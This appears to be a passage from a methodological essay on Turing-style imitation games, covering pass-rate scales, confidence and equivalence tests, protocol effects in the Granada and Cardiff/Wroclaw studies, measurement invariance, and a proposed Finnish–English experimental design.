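A pass rate above 100% means that judges chose the imitator more often than the genuine respondent. Gaps in pass rate are also twice as large as the corresponding gaps in the percentage of correct verdicts, so a ten-point gap in pass rate is a five-point gap in accuracy.

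A common scale can hide how different the games were. ELIZA scores higher than sighted people posing as blind, but that doesn't show ELIZA is the better impostor, because its judges were looking for a machine, while the blind judges were looking for a person who lacked a particular experience.

The conversion also hides a difference in how the studies treated unsure judges. In the American games, a verdict counted as right or wrong even if the judge set the confidence slider to "total guess". Segersven and Henttonen also made their judges choose, but then reclassified the least confident choices, three in all, as undecided. Counting those choices would put the Finnish ratio between −0.06 and 0.11, depending on how many were right.

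Collins and colleagues point out that undecided verdicts leave the pass rate unchanged if those judges would otherwise have split evenly between right and wrong, but they may not have. In one set of their games, judges gave 81 correct verdicts, 30 incorrect and 56 undecided, a ratio of 0.31. If the undecided judges had been right as often as the others, about 73% of the time, the ratio would have been 0.46. A team that allows "don't know" can therefore report a more successful imitator than a team that forbids it, even with the same judges and answers.

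### Chance is not equivalence

The Finnish ratio of 0.03 is about as close to zero as 36 verdicts can produce, but that doesn't make the true ratio zero. The individual verdicts, scored as 1, 0 or −1, had a standard deviation of 0.97. Dividing this by the square root of 36 gives a standard error of about 0.16. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way:

0.03 ± 0.33, or roughly −0.30 to 0.36

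A ratio of 0.36 corresponds to 68% correct. The data are therefore compatible with Finnish judges who, over many more games, would be right anywhere from 35% to 68% of the time. On the sociologists' scale, the measured pass rate was 97%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 64% to 130%.

Segersven and Henttonen counted any result that didn't differ significantly from chance as a pass. This criterion is easier to meet in a small experiment. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute games with online workers, GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42% of 76 games. This was not significantly below chance, so it passed by that criterion. With the same win rate over about 110 games, it would have failed.

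Jones and Bergen acknowledge that their criterion requires confirming a null result. Their check with ELIZA shows that the judges were not all guessing, but not that they would have noticed a difference much smaller than the one between ELIZA and a person. The Finnish experiment had no such check.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains how an equivalence test can show more directly that any difference is too small to matter. The researcher first sets upper and lower limits by choosing the smallest difference that would matter, then tests two claims, that the true difference is above the upper limit and that it is below the lower one. If the data reject both, the researcher concludes that the difference lies within the limits. Checking whether a 90% confidence interval for the difference falls entirely within the limits gives the same decision. American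 drug regulators use a rule of this kind to decide whether two versions of a medicine are interchangeable.

If we treat judges who are right between 40% and 60% of the time as practically guessing, the limits for the ratio are −0.2 and 0.2. The 90% interval for the Finnish result runs from about −0.25 to 0.30, which extends past both limits, so the result fails the test. It would pass only if we also counted 65% correct as practically guessing. LLaMa's fifteen-minute games come closer, with a 90% interval for its win rate of 49% to 62%, but they fail too. Both results leave open whether judges can tell the machine from a person.

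In *Equivalence Tests*, a primer for psychologists, Lakens (2017) recommends setting equivalence limits before seeing the data, because limits chosen afterward can be made to fit. Turing-style tests have no conventional limits, and the right ones depend on the purpose. Whether victims are right 50% or 60% of the time may not matter to someone worried about fraud, because both leave victims badly protected, but it should matter a good deal to someone who wants to claim that a machine's conversation is indistinguishable from a person's.

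Using human impostors as the benchmark adds uncertainty. In New Zealand, judges were right in 43% of the games in which a man posed as a woman, but with only 37 games, the interval ran from 28% to 59%. This didn't affect the conclusion about GPT-4-Turbo, because judges almost always caught it. But if judges had been right 55% of the time against a better model, the experiment could hardly have shown whether that model did worse than the men.

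### Who writes the questions

Collins and colleagues measured how much the procedure alone can change a score. They used their four-step method with students at the University of Granada in Spain, who played games in which men posed as women and women posed as men. In some of the live games that supplied the questions, each role had one player, while in others a group of four discussed what to ask or answer. The later imitators and judges all worked alone.

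| Judges | Individuals' questions | Groups' questions | Groups' questions, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women (men posing as women) | 68% | 36% | 41% |
| Men (women posing as men) | 84% | 57% | 60% |

Questions from groups roughly halved the pass rate when the judges were women and cut it by about a third when they were men. The first study is particularly convincing because each of its 130 judges read dialogues from both kinds of game, so the difference can't have come from stricter judges. Only 17 of the 54 sets of questions came from groups, but the repeat produced similar scores.

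Collins and colleagues think that discussion made players reflect, pool what they knew and drop atypical views. But the genuine respondents also answered in groups, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect came from sharper questions and how much from more typical genuine answers.

Collins and colleagues conclude that meaningful comparisons need similar protocols. If a team let groups write the questions in one country and individuals write them in another, it could easily find a 30-point gap and mistakenly attribute it to the countries.

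It also isn't obvious which protocol is right, and there may be no single "true" pass rate for men posing as women. In *Groups and Individuals*, Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019) ran similar games with British students in teams of two or three and examined their questions. The share of questions about sex was more than three times as high among women playing alone as among women in teams. The women's teams asked only five such questions, three of them about contraception. Teams of both sexes also asked more questions with a factual answer. Evans and colleagues suggest that team players avoided revealing personal experiences to near strangers and kept to what the whole team could agree any man or woman should know. In their view, individual games show how varied a group's members are, while team games show what the members expect of one another.

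### The same score from different questions

Two scores can also be similar for different reasons. Collins and colleagues had straight male students pose as gay in Cardiff and in the Polish city of Wroclaw, with 40 gay men judging in each place. They chose the two countries because their attitudes to homosexuality differ so much, and predicted that straight men would do better in Cardiff. The pass rates of 65% in Cardiff and 58% in Wroclaw were not significantly different (p = 0.40).

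Despite these similar scores, Cardiff may have a substantial advantage, since the reported statistics imply a 95% interval for the difference of about −9 to 23 points. That interval is probably too narrow, because the roughly 200 dialogues in each city reused the questions of a few people. Only 12 gay men took part in the games that supplied the Cardiff questions, and 17 in those for Wroclaw.

The questions themselves differed more clearly:

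| Share of questions | Cardiff | Wroclaw |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for a story or detail from the respondent's life | 32% | 59% |
| Tested knowledge | 33% | 16% |
| Asked about likes and dislikes | 35% | 17% |
| Concerned coming out | 6% | 18% |
| Concerned sex | 23% | 7% |

A straight man in Wroclaw often had to invent a believable piece of personal history, while one in Cardiff more often needed facts or plausible preferences. Collins and colleagues infer that gay men in Poland define their sexuality more by life history, and those in Britain more by the choices open to them. That is possible, but the British team games suggest another explanation. If players ask about sex less when they feel exposed, the Polish judges may have thought the subject important but preferred not to type questions about it in a university computer room.

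A third influence on the score is how varied the group is. Evans and colleagues reason that when members of a group have very different experiences, a wider range of answers will seem plausible, which makes passing easier. An imitator could therefore score higher in one country than in another without knowing more about its people.

### Does a score mean the same thing everywhere?

Psychologists call the missing condition measurement invariance. *Position* (2025), a paper that argues against giving AI systems tests designed for people, quotes a standard definition:

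F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

Here X is the score, ξ is the attribute the test is supposed to measure, y is a particular level of that attribute, g is the group, and F is the distribution of scores. Once we know how much of the attribute someone has, knowing their group should not change the score we expect. In a Turing-style test, two equally convincing imitators should have the same chance of passing even if Finns judge one and Americans judge the other. In Granada, imitators from the same student population had very different chances depending on who wrote the questions.

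Researchers usually check invariance in stages. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a depression questionnaire, first requires the same questions to measure the same attributes in every group. If they don't, researchers cannot compare the groups' scores at all. A stricter stage requires each question to relate equally strongly to the attribute in every group. The strictest also requires people with the same level of the attribute to give the same average answer, whichever group they belong to. Turing-style tests fail at the first stage because every judge writes different questions.

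That standard would rule out almost every comparison in this field, and it may be too strict. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark for the cultural values that language models express, notes that researchers who compare cultures disagree about whether they need full invariance. The well-known index of human values that the benchmark draws on does not have it. Researchers can also treat the whole game as the test item, because the instruction to find the genuine respondent stays the same. Differences between the questions then matter less, but researchers still have to show that the instruction leads to equally hard questions in each group. The cases of Cardiff and Wroclaw suggest that they should not assume this.

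Comparisons between human and machine imitators need the same caution. *GYROval* cites evidence that people who agree with a statement on a personality scale tend to disagree with its opposite, while language models that agree with one tend to agree with both. The questionnaire was evidently measuring something different in the models. Pass rates of 86% for blind people and 97% for ChatGPT could likewise reflect different abilities.

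### The experimenter's regress

Collins and colleagues could not tell whether the Cardiff and Wroclaw result was a discovery or a failed measurement. Straight men in the two cities may understand gay men about equally well, the method may have missed a difference, or Wroclaw's students may be unlike other Poles. To check whether the game had measured the pass rate correctly, they needed to know the correct pass rate, which is what they had run the game to find out. Collins named this circularity the experimenter's regress in his earlier work on how scientists replicate experiments.

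ChatGPT's unexpected pass in Finland raises the same problem. Either the Finnish setting was less of an obstacle than Segersven and Henttonen thought, or their test could not detect the obstacle.

The solution is independent evidence, as it was for early thermometers. Collins and colleagues recommend repeating the games and studying the dialogues, and propose trying the Cardiff questions in Wroclaw. It would also help to include an imitator that judges should catch, as researchers did with ELIZA in California. Researchers should also apply these checks to results they expected. Collins and colleagues describe the analysis of Granada, where the prediction succeeded, as more straightforward than that of the sexuality games, but a faulty test can also confirm a prediction.

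### Is Finnish harder for a model than English?

Segersven and Henttonen predicted that Finnish judges would do better than the judges in comparable American studies, but they tested whether their judges did better than chance, which is a different question. American judges had done worse than chance against the most successful model, so Finnish judges could have outperformed them and still been right only half the time.

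Whether the Finnish test looks harder for the machine depends on which American experiment it is compared with. ChatGPT 5.2's ratio in Finland was 0.03, while GPT-4.5's ratio was −0.46. The difference of 0.49 is nearly three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. But GPT-5's ratio in the fifteen-minute games was −0.19, and the gap between that and the Finnish result is well within the range of chance.

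Neither comparison isolates the effect of language. The Finnish experiment also differed from the American ones in its model, persona, duration and format. Some of these differences probably helped the model and others probably hurt it, and nobody knows their net effect. Segersven and Henttonen ran no games in English, so they could not compare the two languages under the same conditions.

The Finnish experiment therefore neither supports nor refutes the claim that Finnish is no harder for models than English.

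### A design that could answer the question

An experiment that varied language and judges separately could do better. Because both languages have to be possible for everyone, the players would be fluent in Finnish and English. Half would live in Finland and half in the United States, and the researchers would randomly assign each person to one language:

| | Game in Finnish | Game in English |
|---|---|---|
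| Players living in Finland | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
| Players living in the United States | Arm 3 | Arm 4 |

Within each arm, the judge and the human respondent would come from the same population. Comparing arm 1 with arm 2, and arm 3 with arm 4, would isolate the effect of language. Comparing down the columns would show how much the two populations differ when they use the same language.

Everything else would stay the same, including the model, the time allowed, the way the answers appear and the treatment of unsure judges. The games should run at the same time, because companies withdraw models. Each language would need several model-written prompts, spread evenly across the games, so that one unusually good or bad prompt isn't mistaken for an effect of the language. Each arm should include some games against a weak machine such as ELIZA.

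To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 65% correct at the usual 5% significance level, the experiment would need about 170 games per arm, or 680 altogether. Smaller differences are much more expensive:

| Aim | Games per arm |
|---|---|
| Detect 50% against 65% correct | 170 |
| Detect 50% against 60% correct | 390 |
| Detect 50% against 55% correct | 1,570 |
| Show that two arms differ by less than 15 points, if they are really equal | 190 |
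| Show that two arms differ by less than 10 points, if they are really equal | 430 |

These figures assume that every game has a new judge. Finding out whether language matters more in one country than in the other would take about twice as many games for an effect of the same size, because the researcher would be comparing two differences, each with its own error.

Bilingual players are not typical. Some would be writing in their second language, and their mistakes could make them seem more human or just odd. A fifth arm of Americans who speak only English would show whether the bilinguals' results resemble those of the people in earlier studies.

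Two further checks would make the results easier to interpret. *Lost in Translation* (2026), which compares measures of language-model bias across languages, notes that earlier studies do not report how much results vary when the same procedure is repeated in the same language. Researchers could measure this by running an English arm twice, with new players and new prompts. If the two English results differed by ten points, a ten-point gap between English and Finnish would be unremarkable. After asking their own questions, judges could also ask both respondents a few standard questions, translated as closely as possible. The answers would show whether a gap persists when the questions are equally hard, although translation can change their difficulty.

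Replacing the judges with a program would be cheaper, but the measurement itself could then vary with the language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade other systems' answers, found that every evaluator's average scores varied significantly with the language. Detectors that rely on word probabilities have another problem, because language models process text in short pieces called tokens, and the same content can take many more tokens in one language than in another. *Lost in Translation* explains that scores based on those probabilities are therefore not in the same units across languages.

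### Which conclusions would follow

A design like this could show how hard one setting is for a model relative to another. If judges were right 65% of the time in Finnish and 50% in English, with everything else equal, Finnish would be harder for that model with those prompts and players. The result might not hold for next year's model, which could have learnt from more Finnish text.

A comparison could also show which clues mislead judges, and in which tests. The Finnish judges, for example, mistook colloquial language for a sign of a human. If the same judges made this mistake less often in English, that would suggest they falsely believe that machines can't write casual Finnish. If they made it equally often, they would probably have the same misconception about informal writing in any language. The researchers would also have to record how informally the human respondents wrote in each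 language, to separate the judges' beliefs from the evidence in front of them.

Repeated games could track change over time. Evans and colleagues imagine how games about gender would have changed over the past forty or fifty years, and they expect such data to be easy to compare because the method needs so little standardisation. The Granada case suggests that this is too optimistic, at least if the protocol changes. Tests of machines have a further difficulty, because a rising pass rate could come from better models or from worse judges. Since ELIZA stays the same, a change in its score under an otherwise unchanged procedure would mean that the people have changed. Researchers could also ask new judges to read old transcripts.

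Better controls would establish more firmly that one score is higher than another, but they would not make any of these results a measure of general intelligence, because judges would still be deciding who seems human. A researcher also could not infer equal understanding from equal scores, because the imitators may have answered different kinds of question, as they did in Cardiff and Wroclaw.

Ranking cultures would be even harder to justify. The researchers could randomly assign people to a language but not to a country, so they couldn't tell which of the many differences between Finns and Americans had caused a gap. A high pass rate in one country might mean that its people vary a lot, or that its judges avoid intimate questions or know little about chatbots, so it would not show that the country's culture is simple or easy to learn. Adding more countries might reveal which of these explanations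 fits best, but students at one university in each would still be a poor basis for judging whole nations.
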